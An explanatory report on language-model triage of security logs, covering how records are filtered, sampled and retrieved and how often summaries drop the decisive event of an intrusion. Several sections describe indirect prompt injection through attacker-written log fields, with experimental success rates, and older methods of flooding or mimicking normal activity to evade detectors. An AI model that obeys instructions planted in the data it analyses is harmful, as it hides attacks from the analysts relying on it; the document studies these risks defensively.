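# Attacks on AI log triage, and whether summaries keep the decisive event

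## Who writes security logs and what AI triage does with them

In AI log triage, language models read the records that computers keep of their activity and pick out the ones that point to an attack. This happens mostly in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. The team works from telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that machines produce, and nobody can read more than a small fraction of it. Triage means deciding which records or alerts deserve attention, and in what order. For decades analysts did this by hand and with fixed rules, and language models now do part of it. By June 2026 Google Cloud's triage agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

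Unlike in most uses of language models, attackers write much of what the model reads in log triage. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a system therefore needs to know how often it loses a decisive event when no one interferes, and how often it does so when someone is trying to cause the loss. A decisive event is a record or small group of records without which nobody would recognize the attack.

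### From a web request to an analyst's screen

Suppose a stranger sends a request to a company's public web server. The server answers it and adds a line to its access log:

`203.0.113.7 - - [05/Dec/2026:03:42:10 +0000] "GET /products?id=17 HTTP/1.1" 200 2326 "-" "Mozilla/5.0"`

From left to right, the line holds the network address the request came from, two blanks where a user's identity would go, the time, the request itself, a status code (200 means success), the size of the reply in bytes, a blank where the client can name the page it came from, and a label for the visitor's browser. Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a common web server program, calls this layout the Combined Log Format. This line is harmless. An attacker might have replaced the product number in the requested address with a fragment of database code, hoping the server would run it, and the server would have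 logged that request in the same way.

A copy of the line then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs, searches them and raises alerts. Firewalls, laptops and applications use different log formats, so the SIEM has to parse each line into named fields and make the names consistent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of one source using "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress". The SIEM also has to reconcile timestamps from different time zones. It then compares the records with a baseline of normal activity and with a set of rules, such as one that checks for database commands in a requested address. When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, which joins a queue.

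With AI triage, a model examines each alert before a person does. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how this works in one agent, a language model that can call tools. The agent waits five minutes by default so that late records can arrive, then examines the alert and its metadata. If it classifies the alert as low risk, the investigation ends there. Otherwise it searches the stored logs for context, checks addresses and file fingerprints against lists of known threats, works out which program on the machine started which, and may plan more searches based on the results. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The analyst then sees a panel with a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level and a short explanation, which is several steps removed from the request an outsider originally sent.

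### Who chooses the value in each field

The server writes the log line, but outsiders supply a lot of its content.

| Field | What it holds | Who chooses the value |
|---|---|---|
| Browser label | The name and version of the program making the request | The sender, who can put any text there |
| Requested address | The page or file wanted, with any parameters | The sender |
| Attempted username | The name entered at a login prompt | Whoever is trying to log in, whether or not the account exists |
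| Domain name looked up | The site name that a machine asked to have translated into a network address | The person or program that starts the lookup, which may be an attacker's software or a link an attacker sent |
| Server timestamp | The time the request arrived | The server's clock |
| Source address | The network address at the other end of the connection | Usually the network, with exceptions |

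The exceptions for the source address come from proxies, machines that pass requests along on behalf of others. Apache notes that a server behind a proxy logs the proxy's address, not the visitor's. Administrators often want the visitor's address instead, and a sample configuration in Teradata's *Apache Log Configuration* shows how to take it from a header in the request. A header is text sent with the request, so the sender can fill it in unless the proxy overwrites it. The logged address may therefore be one the visitor supplied rather than one the server observed, depending on one line in a configuration file.

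Usernames can be unreliable too. The manual advises against trusting the name if the status code is 401, meaning that the server refused the login, because nobody has yet proved the name is theirs. It also warns that log files may hold client text without escaping, the step that neutralizes special characters. Engineers knew long before language models that raw logs need careful handling, but models now process these logs, and they take in ordinary sentences as well as control characters.

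*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes an attacker who has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter a log once the server has stored it. The attacker only needs to send traffic to a public service. To get text in front of a model that reads web pages or documents, an attacker must first place it somewhere a user will later retrieve it. With logs, the victim's own equipment delivers the text because it is designed to record suspicious traffic.

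### Labeling, summarizing and recommending

Models in a SOC do three different jobs, and a mistake means something different in each.

Labeling a record or an alert means assigning it to one of a few categories, such as benign, suspicious or malicious. Errors are easy to count if somebody knows the right answers, but they can be hard to notice in daily work. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. The reasoning behind each verdict stays on file, but an analyst would have to search the resolved alerts to find one wrongly marked "false positive".

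When a model summarizes a day of logs in one paragraph, it has to leave out nearly everything, and there is no fixed list of answers to check the summary against. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. Coverage is the share of the source's important events that the summary mentions. A summary can be completely faithful and still useless if it omits the one break-in. The omission rate measures this failure as the share of decisive events that a summary leaves out.

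Recommending a response means proposing to cut a machine off from the network, suspend an account, or do nothing. Many SOCs run a companion to the SIEM called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries out prewritten "playbooks" when set conditions hold. In Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*, the model's verdict can be one of those conditions. A playbook might isolate a machine automatically if the verdict is "malicious" and only flag it for review if the verdict is "suspicious". It can also pause for human approval, or close alerts that earlier steps have confirmed as benign. Mistaking an attack for harmless activity does damage, and so does the reverse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that badly configured automation may treat ordinary users as intruders and disrupt the business.

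Products tend to combine these jobs. Google's triage panel shows a verdict, a written explanation and suggested next steps, and a reader may not notice that the evidence behind each differs in quality. Research has focused on the earlier stages. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviewed 145 papers on language models and logs and found that parsing and anomaly detection (a form of labeling) made up roughly two-thirds of the work. Most studies of summarization are recent.

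### Instructions and evidence in one stream of text

To get any of these outputs, a program builds a prompt by joining the log records to the developer's instruction, such as one to classify the records that follow. The model receives this prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text, so a browser label that a stranger chose is in the same sequence as the developer's instruction. The model produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from everything so far.

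In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data that a language model will later read, so that the model follows them instead of its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Bing's chat service and code-completion tools. According to the paper, applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". The attacker doesn't need direct access to the application, because the model only has to read the planted text, meaning words an attacker puts into a log, file or code change to influence the model.

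This problem resembles SQL injection, the database attack from the example above, in which a value that a visitor typed runs as a command. Parameterized queries prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's value to the database separately, so the database never treats the value as a command. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models have no equivalent. Developers can wrap the log text in markers and tell the model that everything between them is data, and model makers can train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything else. Both make an attack harder, but neither gives the guarantee that a database gives, because the markers are more tokens in the same stream and the ranking is only a learned tendency. David C calls such a system an "inherently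 confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider may persuade it to misuse its privileges, and advises limiting the damage a confused model can do. If an organization cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

This argument is about guarantees and doesn't establish how often planted text works. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on one small model, planted text succeeded in 0% to 96% of trials, depending on the wording, the task and the defenses.

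A log analyst cannot freely discard hostile text, because that text is often the evidence. A program that screens job applications, by contrast, could discard any sentence addressed to it and lose little. In logs, a request that carries an attack on the database can also carry a message to the model, and Pandey and Bhujang treat this as what separates logs from other channels for indirect prompt injection.

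### Why almost all alarms are false

Even with no planted text anywhere, rarity alone makes this work hard. Take a company that logs 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.9 of the 10 malicious events. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. The share of alarms that are real is

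9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098.

So the analysts face about 1,010 alarms, and under 1% of them are real.

This argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the thing tested for is. Axelsson imagined a small site with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. In the company above, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds only a tenth of a true alarm per day, whereas cutting the false alarm rate tenfold removes 900 false ones. Axelsson believed that if most alarms were false, the person on duty would soon learn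 to ignore them all.

Axelsson's figures were assumptions, but a later measurement was starker. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyzed more than 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from attacks that had failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule matched the activity it was written to match but the organization had a legitimate reason for that activity. To dismiss benign triggers correctly, a model needs information about the organization that the log line does not contain. The study covered one research institution with an unusually open network, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere. The broad pattern is less in doubt; *The Exclusion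 Ratchet* (2026) describes the whole literature on coping with alerts as a response to Axelsson's result.

The same arithmetic explains why SOCs want a model to triage alarms. If a model reads the 1,010 alarms and correctly classifies 99% of the real ones and 99% of the false ones, it passes on about 10 of each. An analyst then opens about 20 alarms instead of 1,010, which saves a short-staffed team a lot of work. But this result depends on the 1% error rate holding for the ten malicious records as well as the thousand harmless ones, and an attacker may have chosen the wording of those ten.

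### Why "nothing unusual" scores so well

Scored record by record, a summarizer that ignores its input and always reports "nothing unusual" is correct on 999,990 of 1,000,000 records, or 99.999%. The detector that caught nearly everything scores lower, at about 99.9%, because its thousand false alarms count as errors.

Grading whole summaries instead of individual records still gives a high score to a summarizer that always reports "nothing unusual." Suppose it handles the day's records in 1,000 batches of 1,000. If all ten malicious records belong to one intrusion and fall in the same batch, 999 of the 1,000 reports are correct. If each malicious record falls in a different batch, 990 are correct. At the supercomputing center, a labeler that answered "no successful attack" to every alert would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

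Axelsson also analyzed what he called the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm almost always means the absence of an intrusion, however poor the detector. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in that, which is reasonable if the worry is false alarms. But it is a serious concern for someone buying a summarizer, because a system that has never noticed an attack can still produce months of correct quiet reports. The omission rate would reveal this failure, since a summarizer that always reports "nothing unusual" leaves out 100% of decisive events.

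### Accidental loss and loss an attacker causes

A decisive event can go missing without any tampering. Sometimes it never reaches the SIEM. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an organization that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, and so can miss activity on the other two. Sometimes the record arrives but triggers no alert, either because no rule matches it or because a maintainer has added an exclusion, a clause that stops a rule from firing on activity the organization considers normal. Yang and colleagues had forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from the years their alert data covered, and the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of them.

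One of the 11 shows how a decisive event can set off far fewer alerts than the events around it. In November 2021 an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database and downloaded three files two minutes later. The compromised server then scanned other machines and tried to log in to them. Nearly all the alerts on the researchers' timeline concern that later activity, including 1,069 for login attempts. One other alert is for a scan from the attacker's own address, and none is for the download. A summary faithful to those alerts would describe the scanning and login attempts but leave out how the attacker got in.

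A loss counts as attacker-caused, rather than accidental, only if the attacker interferes with the records or the model. With planted text, for example, the record reaches the model, but the text leads the model to drop the record, play it down or label it harmless. Intent is not enough, since every intruder wants to go unnoticed. If an intruder uses only the system's own administrative tools, the records resemble routine work, and a model that overlooks them has made an ordinary, accidental mistake.

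A summary that omits an event by accident looks the same to an analyst as one that omits it because of text an attacker wrote, but the two kinds of omission need to be measured differently. A team can estimate the accidental rate by running the system on past attacks and counting what it drops, and the estimate should hold as long as the logs and the model stay much the same. Even a low accidental rate doesn't put an upper limit on omissions caused by an attacker, who chooses the wording and can change it.

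AI triage also misses events when it lacks capacity. Google Cloud usually limits its triage agent to around 10 investigations an hour per customer, or about 240 a day, and leaves the remaining alerts to manual triage. The supercomputing center's SOC received 24,000 alerts on its quietest days, so at that quota the agent would have investigated about 1% of them.

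## Choosing which records the model reads

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The web server line shown earlier is roughly 60 tokens, so a company that logs a million such events a day produces about 60 million tokens. A model that accepts a million tokens in one prompt could read less than 2% of them. Sending the model only alerts reduces the load, but according to Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, an enterprise still gets more than 3,000 alerts a day, and many organizations don't investigate nearly half of them.

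So something has to discard most of the records before the model starts. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models used to run networks and computer systems, notes that such pipelines rarely pass along raw logs. They usually sort messages into types, combine them into sequences or counts, and score the result. If one of these steps drops the decisive event, a better model can't recover it, and the model's answer won't show that the event existed.

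### Severity filters

The simplest way to cut down a log is to keep only records above a certain severity. The programmer who wrote the message, or whoever wrote the detection rule, usually sets its severity in advance for all messages of that kind. A failing disk is marked as an error, and a successful login as routine information. A severity filter therefore loses ordinary kinds of events that matter only because of who did them, when, or from where, such as a login with a stolen password. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 87 core studies, reports a widely held view that severity alone is a poor way to rank alerts. Better rankings also use the importance of the machine and the past behavior of the user, which requires an organization to keep track of its machines and users.

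Some filters learn from analysts' past decisions instead. Their designers try to suppress as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of real attacks suppressed below a limit, typically 2%. Ndichu and colleagues cite DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can label a whole group at once. In an evaluation that included real enterprise data, it cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. That error rate could still be significant if it is a share of all events, because 0.001% of a million is 10, the total number of malicious events in the example company from the previous section.

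Test data can also make a filter look safer than it is. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a SIEM and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to language-model agents. Of these, 433 were successful logins to a mail server, all harmless. A filter that dropped successful mail logins would have removed about a third of the alerts without losing any from the attack. At a company where an intruder has an employee's mail password, the same filter would discard the decisive event, the intruder's login. In the same test data, 187 of the 225 attack alerts came from a rule that fires on failed web requests, which any public server receives all day.

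### One line per template

Logs are repetitive, so many systems group messages by log template, the fixed wording that remains after a parser removes the changing values. They then keep one example of each template and a count. Consider three lines from a server that employees log in to remotely:

```
Accepted password for mlopez from 10.0.4.17 port 51122
Accepted password for tchen from 10.0.4.31 port 49870
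Accepted password for backup-admin from 198.51.100.23 port 60214
```

All three lines share the template "Accepted password for [user] from [address] port [number]". Suppose the server writes 5,000 such lines in a day, and the third records an intruder logging in from outside the company with a stolen administrator password. The model receives the template, one example and the number 5,000. If the system picks its example at random, it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of picking the intruder's line. If it picks any other line, the model's only trace of the break-in is a count of 5,000 instead of 4,999.

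Grouping is much better at keeping events whose wording is new. If a program prints a crash message it has never printed before, that message gets its own line even though it occurred only once. This depends on which parts of a message the parser treats as wording and which as values, a boundary that Ma and colleagues describe as ambiguous in real logs. A parser that mistakes a command's name for a value will merge an unusual command with thousands of ordinary ones, and such errors carry over into every later step.

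One remedy is to list the rarest values next to each template, so that the outside address stands out. This helps only if the values are unusual. Tsegai and colleagues checked this for their 225 attack alerts by masking the time and process number in each log line and searching for an identical line with the opposite label. They found a match for only 3 of the 225, and in those cases an analyst would have had to look at the surrounding events. The other attack lines all differed somewhere from the harmless ones, although such a difference does not always help identify an attack.

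The same trade-off appears in systems that record as a graph which program started another and which files each one touched. One of them, DEPCOMM, merges groups of related programs, and in its tests it shrank the graphs by 97.5% without hurting detection. Ndichu and colleagues caution that such merging can hide rare attack paths.

### Sampling

Random sampling treats every record alike, which makes its losses easy to calculate. Take a log of 100,000 events, 3 of them decisive, and a uniform sample of 1,000. Each event has a 1% chance of being in the sample and a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample misses all three is

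0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97.

If a log of 100,000 events contains three decisive ones, about 97% of random samples of 1,000 events will include none of them. Only about one sample in a million will include all three, which matters if the analyst needs all of them to recognize the attack. Ten fresh samples, taken together, would still miss all three about 74% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one would require a sample of about 63,000 events, which leaves little reason to sample.

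A sample works well for questions about proportions, such as what share of logins fail. It also tends to keep the parts of an attack that produce many alerts. In the supercomputing center's break-in, a 1% sample would include about 11 of the 1,069 alerts for login attempts but would have a 1 in 100 chance of including the single alert for the intruder's own scan.

A team can instead take a fixed quota from each category, which is called stratified sampling. Tsegai and colleagues chose their 1,247 alerts this way. They sampled attack alerts by the phase of the attack, which kept the two that recorded an intruder gaining administrator rights. They could do this because they already knew which alerts belonged to the attack. A SOC has to stratify by something it can see beforehand, such as the detection rule or the template. A quota for each template doesn't single out the stolen-password login,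 because it is one of 5,000 lines with the same template.

### Time windows

A system can also read everything from a limited period, such as the last hour or the 15 minutes around an alert, but this approach misses slow attacks. Suppose an intruder guesses a password on Monday, logs in with it on Wednesday and copies a database on Friday. With hourly windows, the model reads these events in three separate prompts, and each may look innocent on its own. Such attacks are common enough that Ndichu and colleagues treat them as a separate research area, since the traces can spread over several machines and several weeks. Some systems summarize each window and then summarize those summaries, but this brings the events together only if the first summaries kept all of them.

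Other windows hold a fixed number of records, so they cover less time as traffic rises. A window of 10,000 records covers 100 minutes when 100 arrive each minute, but only one minute when 10,000 do. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, warned that an attacker could flood a simple sliding window with alerts to prevent it from connecting related events. They preferred a design that keeps the latest alert for each possible step of an attack, however old it is.

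### Retrieval

Retrieval is the search step that picks which stored records the model reads. In one common form, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program cuts the logs into chunks and represents each chunk as a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. It turns the analyst's question into a similar list, then gives the model the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. Alternatively, an agent can write its own searches, such as one for all records involving a given address over a certain period.

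In both cases the result depends on the question. A search for failed logins may miss the successful login that followed them, because that record ranks too low to be included or doesn't match at all. Retrieval can therefore miss an event that nobody thought to ask about, or that the search described in the wrong words.

Searches also limit how much they return, partly because extra records can make the results worse. *SherAgent* (2026), which presents an agent that traces attacks backward through logs, reports a test of how many filtered results to keep from each query. Keeping one gave the most accurate filtering but required more queries. Keeping more than three reduced accuracy and saved no further queries, so the developers settled on three. The paper also lists improper filtering or merging of logs as one possible reason for a missing link between two events in an attack.

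Tsegai and colleagues tested agents that each started with a single alert and had to find everything else by searching the SIEM. They compared five agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In the ReAct design, the agent uses each search result to decide what to do next. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For a simpler design that made at most three searches and answered in one pass, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across all five designs, the agents wrongly dismissed attack alerts 602 times, and in 211 of those cases they had retrieved no records.

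An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, and the agent may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Treating "no records" as "no attack" is still usually right, and it looks more reliable when attacks are rarer. In a sample where 18% of the alerts were attacks, 1,148 investigations retrieved nothing and ended in dismissal, and 937 of them (82%) concerned harmless alerts.

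These figures don't prove that the empty searches caused the dismissals, because an alert that is hard to investigate may also be hard to judge. One comparison suggests that the searches mattered. ReAct and the one-pass design both found records for the same 120 attack alerts, of which ReAct passed 79 to an analyst and the one-pass design passed 85. They judged about equally well when they had records, but ReAct ended up with none much more often. Repeated searching didn't help either. ReAct passed 86.5% of attack alerts to an analyst when every search returned something, and 11.9% after two searches had returned nothing.

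The exact rates may not carry over to other attacks, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website, and newer models may write better searches. But some of the loss is clearly avoidable. Tsegai and colleagues later built a system that dismisses an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has done a reasonably complete investigation, so an empty search isn't enough. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the best of the five earlier designs missed 40.4%. The new system also had separate agents challenge and judge each proposed verdict, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rule about empty searches alone. It also left more work for analysts, who received 18.4% of all alerts instead of between 8.5% and 14.0%.

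### Planted text and the search step

Retrieval also determines whether planted text reaches the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured retrieval separately in a RAG system that summarized security logs. The experimenters placed an instruction in the browser label of a log entry, then asked for a summary of suspicious logins and directory traversal (requests that try to reach files outside a website's own folder). They tested five small open models on logs of 10, 50 or 100 entries. The planted text appeared once, several times, or once in wording that resembled a security event. The three log sizes and three ways of planting the text gave nine conditions, each with 250 runs, for a total of 2,250.

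The attack succeeded in 362 runs, an overall attack success rate of 16.1%. The rates for the separate conditions were far apart:

| Entries in the log | One planted entry | Repeated planted entries | One disguised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

In an earlier version of the test, the experimenters couldn't tell whether a zero success rate meant that the model had resisted the planted text or had never received it, so they began recording how often the search retrieved the planted entry. The 500 runs in the two conditions marked "never retrieved" can't be used to judge the models. Excluding them raises the success rate to 20.7% (362 of 1,750 runs). The other two zeros are more informative, because the search retrieved the planted entry every time and no model followed it. With 100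 entries and repeated planted text, the search again retrieved the planted entry every time, but the attack worked in only 1.2% of runs.

Oddly, the search always found the disguised entry among 100 logs but never among 50, while it always found the plain entry among 50 but never among 100. A search usually returns the same results when the query and logs are the same, so 250 runs may amount to a single trial of the retrieval step. With different background logs, the pattern might have reversed.

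The attack's success rate also varied widely by model. Averaged over all nine conditions, the attack succeeded in 26.4% of runs with Qwen 2.5 7B, 26.0% with Mistral 7B, 13.8% with Llama 3.1 8B, 11.8% with Gemma 2 9B and 2.4% with Phi-3 Mini. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model only because it has the lowest rate, since that model may just be bad at following instructions in general, including planted ones. All five models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products.

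Adding more logs seems to have diluted the planted text, but a SOC can't count on that. Small organizations have small logs, and an analyst who narrows an investigation to the ten most relevant records creates the conditions in which the attack worked best. A SOC also can't rely on searches missing the planted text. Chang, Bao and colleagues report in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that searches with natural questions rarely retrieve ordinary planted text, but that a determined attacker can get around this.

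The 16.1% success rate in *The blind sentinel* measures how often the summary passed on a contact address the attacker had planted. The study does not report how often summaries left out the attack. The responses that Emerging Evaluations Project quotes still include a report of a critical anomaly, followed by an instruction to contact the attacker about it, so an analyst would at least know that something was wrong.

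The two "never retrieved" conditions have some of the worst results in the table for someone worried about omissions, because the model did not see the planted entry, an attacker's record, in any of the 500 runs. In the experiment, this counts as an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible result for the defense.

### Hiding by volume and by imitation

Attackers could evade automated monitoring long before language models, and many of their methods need no planted text. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, examined network intrusion detection systems, which monitor copies of passing traffic and raise an alarm when they recognize a suspicious pattern. Because these systems only monitor copies, the network keeps running when they fail. An attacker who exhausts a system's memory or processing time can then continue unobserved. Ptacek and Newsham called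 this "fail-open", in contrast to a good firewall, which blocks all traffic if it crashes. They tested four of the most popular products and found all of them vulnerable. AI log triage also fails open, because traffic continues whether or not the model reads the logs.

Attackers can also overwhelm the staff who handle alerts. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) showed that an outsider could use fake attack traffic to set off, at will, nearly all the alarms in Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system. Enough false alarms could hide a real attack. They could also lead staff to filter out one kind of alarm as noise, so that a later attack could go unnoticed. In March 2001 the FBI warned about a tool that automated such floods. Tedesco and Aickelin describe three possible results: the storage fills up, the system loses alerts because it can't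 keep pace, or the analyst can no longer tell real attacks from false ones.

Snort's developers responded by making it ignore traffic that wasn't part of a genuine connection. This made false alarms harder to produce but could not cover attacks that need only a single packet. Another response is to cap the number of alerts per second, which protects the analyst but may throw away the one alert that matters. To stop a flood of one kind of alert from crowding out another, Tedesco and Aickelin proposed a separate cap for each step of a possible attack, along with a count of the alerts held back. Their method resembles stratified sampling and has the same weakness, because it treats all alerts about the same step as identical. They admitted this was unrealistic but considered the loss acceptable.

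Some of the reduction methods described above handle a flood better than others. If the log of 100,000 events grows to a million and the sample stays at 1,000, the chance of missing all three decisive events rises from 97% to 99.7%. A severity filter doesn't help if the false alerts carry a high severity. Grouping by template works better when a flood is repetitive, because it collapses hundreds of thousands of similar lines into one line with a huge count, which is itself a warning.

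Grouping is weaker against attackers who imitate normal activity. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that learn which requests a program normally makes to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network connection. The detector they examined most closely compared short sequences of requests with sequences it had recorded during normal use. They showed that someone who knew how it worked could make an attack look normal, and they modified an existing attack so that the detector missed it. They also noted that almost all such detectors ignored the details of each request, so opening an ordinary system file looked the same as opening the file that stores passwords. A system that keeps one line per template discards the same kind of detail, so an odd value that a language model might have noticed never reaches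 it.

No one appears to have published a test of an AI triage system under a deliberate flood of alerts. Ndichu and colleagues found that researchers working on alert ranking and on language models in SOCs had mostly not tested against attackers who adapt to the defense. Tsegai and colleagues gave their agents one alert at a time, so a large volume of alerts could have affected only what the searches returned. *The blind sentinel* varied the size of the log, but only from 10 entries to 100. The planted text was mostly less effective in the larger logs, probably because more entries competed for the model's attention. An attacker's other records would face the same competition, but the experimenters did not count how many of those the summaries left out.

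## Whether log summaries keep the decisive event

Even when filters and searches pass the record of a break-in to the model, the model may leave it out of the summary. This section looks at how often that happens. In the tests described here, nobody planted text to influence the model, so any omission was accidental.

### Faithfulness, coverage and omission rate

To measure faithfulness, an evaluator splits the summary into statements and calculates the share that the log supports. To measure coverage, the evaluator lists the important events in the log and checks whether each one appears in the summary. The omission rate counts only the decisive events that are missing. A log may contain just one decisive event, so the rate means little until the evaluator has collected many summaries.

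A log might record ten important events, of which nine are routine problems such as disk failures and restarts, and the tenth is an intruder logging in. If a summary makes 12 statements, all supported by the log, and mentions only the nine routine events, its faithfulness is 100% and its coverage is 90%, but it omits the intrusion, which is the only decisive event.

Averaging over many logs doesn't fix this. Suppose two summarizers each process 100 such logs and leave out one important event from each. The first drops an event at random, so it loses the intrusion in about 10 logs. The second always drops the rarest kind of event, which is the intrusion, so it loses the intrusion in all 100. Both have 100% faithfulness and 90% coverage, but their omission rates are about 10% and 100%.

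Omissions are also harder to check than false statements. An evaluator can check a false statement against the source, but missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. The evaluator needs a separate list of what the summary should include, and people and models disagree about what belongs on it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written medical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same details. The models' agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given a written grading guide, reached 0.66. Logs may be harder still, because a successful login is important only if the person logging in stole the password.

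### Scores that count shared words

An easier method needs no list of events. A person writes a reference summary, and a program counts how many of its words also appear in the model's summary. The best-known scores of this kind are ROUGE scores, and ROUGE-1 counts single words. Its recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's summary, and its precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference. The two are often combined into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

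Here is a reference summary of 40 words:

> Backups finished on all servers overnight. Two disks reported errors and a technician replaced both. The mail server restarted after an update. Staff logins peaked at nine. An outsider logged in as administrator. Web traffic stayed within its usual range.

The sentence about the intrusion has six words. A summary that repeats everything else keeps 34 of the 40, so its recall is 85%.

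| Summary | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference without the intrusion sentence | 85% | 100% | 92% |
| Only the intrusion sentence | 15% | 100% | 26% |
| The whole reference, with "An outsider" changed to "No outsider" | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

An analyst would much prefer the second summary to the first, and the third is dangerous, but the F1 scores rank them in the opposite order. ROUGE gives "administrator" the same weight as "overnight". The intrusion also counts for less as the reference gets longer. In a 400-word reference, leaving out the same six words would lower recall by only 1.5 percentage points. A summary that reports the intrusion in different words gets little credit for it.

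### How researchers have tested log summaries

*LogEval* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for language models on logs, relied on such scores. It tested 18 models, now long out of date, on four tasks, including summarization. The logs came from six systems, including a supercomputer, a distributed file system and a network proxy, and people had already written reference summaries for them. Each model received 20 of the 4,000 log lines at a time. The prompts asked for key events and phrases or for recurring content, but a decisive event may occur only once.

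Cui and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE-1 and with a measure they called accuracy. To calculate accuracy, a program turns the summary and the reference into lists of numbers and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Any summary scoring above 0.25 counted as correct. Given no worked examples, Claude 3 Sonnet was correct by this measure on 85% of the English tasks and GPT-4 on 51.5%.

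A threshold of 0.25 is lenient. If the lists are simple word counts, the summary above that leaves out the intrusion has a similarity of 0.93 to its reference, and the one that mentions only the intrusion has 0.44, so both would count as correct.

LogSummary, an older program that ranks and extracts key phrases, achieved a recall of 100% on the same data. Cui and colleagues concluded that it fully covered the essential information. But recall depends on what the reference summaries contain, and these came from the same earlier project as LogSummary. If the people who wrote them left out an event, a summarizer could leave it out too without lowering its recall.

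The batches were also small. A summarizer can mention most of what happened in 20 lines, so it rarely has to choose between a decisive event and a routine one. A company that logs a million events a day would have 50,000 such batches, and would then have to summarize the summaries.

*LogEval*'s separate test of anomaly detection includes a real case of the "nothing unusual" problem. A detector called NeuralLog labeled 97% of the test items correctly but found none of the anomalies. Another, LogRobust, was less accurate, at 95%, but found 55% of them. (The F1 score printed for LogRobust, 0.09, doesn't fit its other figures, which imply about 0.41.) Among the language models, LLaMA 2 7B labeled 94.3% of the English items correctly and GPT-4 labeled 33.3% correctly, yet their F1 scores were almost the same (0.095 and 0.097). Accuracy was almost useless for judging whether a model could find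 the rare items.

*Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) reports similar failures. On some datasets, three detectors based on language models found no true anomalies. Models used without outside knowledge tended to make the opposite error, labeling many normal events as anomalies, and the small ones flagged nearly everything.

The LLM4Log review, whose literature search ended in November 2025, gives the broadest view of log summarization. According to Ma and colleagues, most log summarizers work in the same order. A program first groups the logs by time, component, severity or template, then selects representative lines, errors and names. A model then writes a narrative or fills in a timeline. Some summarizers present the selected lines instead, which makes misstatements less likely, but the selection step can still miss something. One assistant,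 logSage, selects and groups evidence before a controlled rewriting step, which mainly helps keep the summary faithful to the logs.
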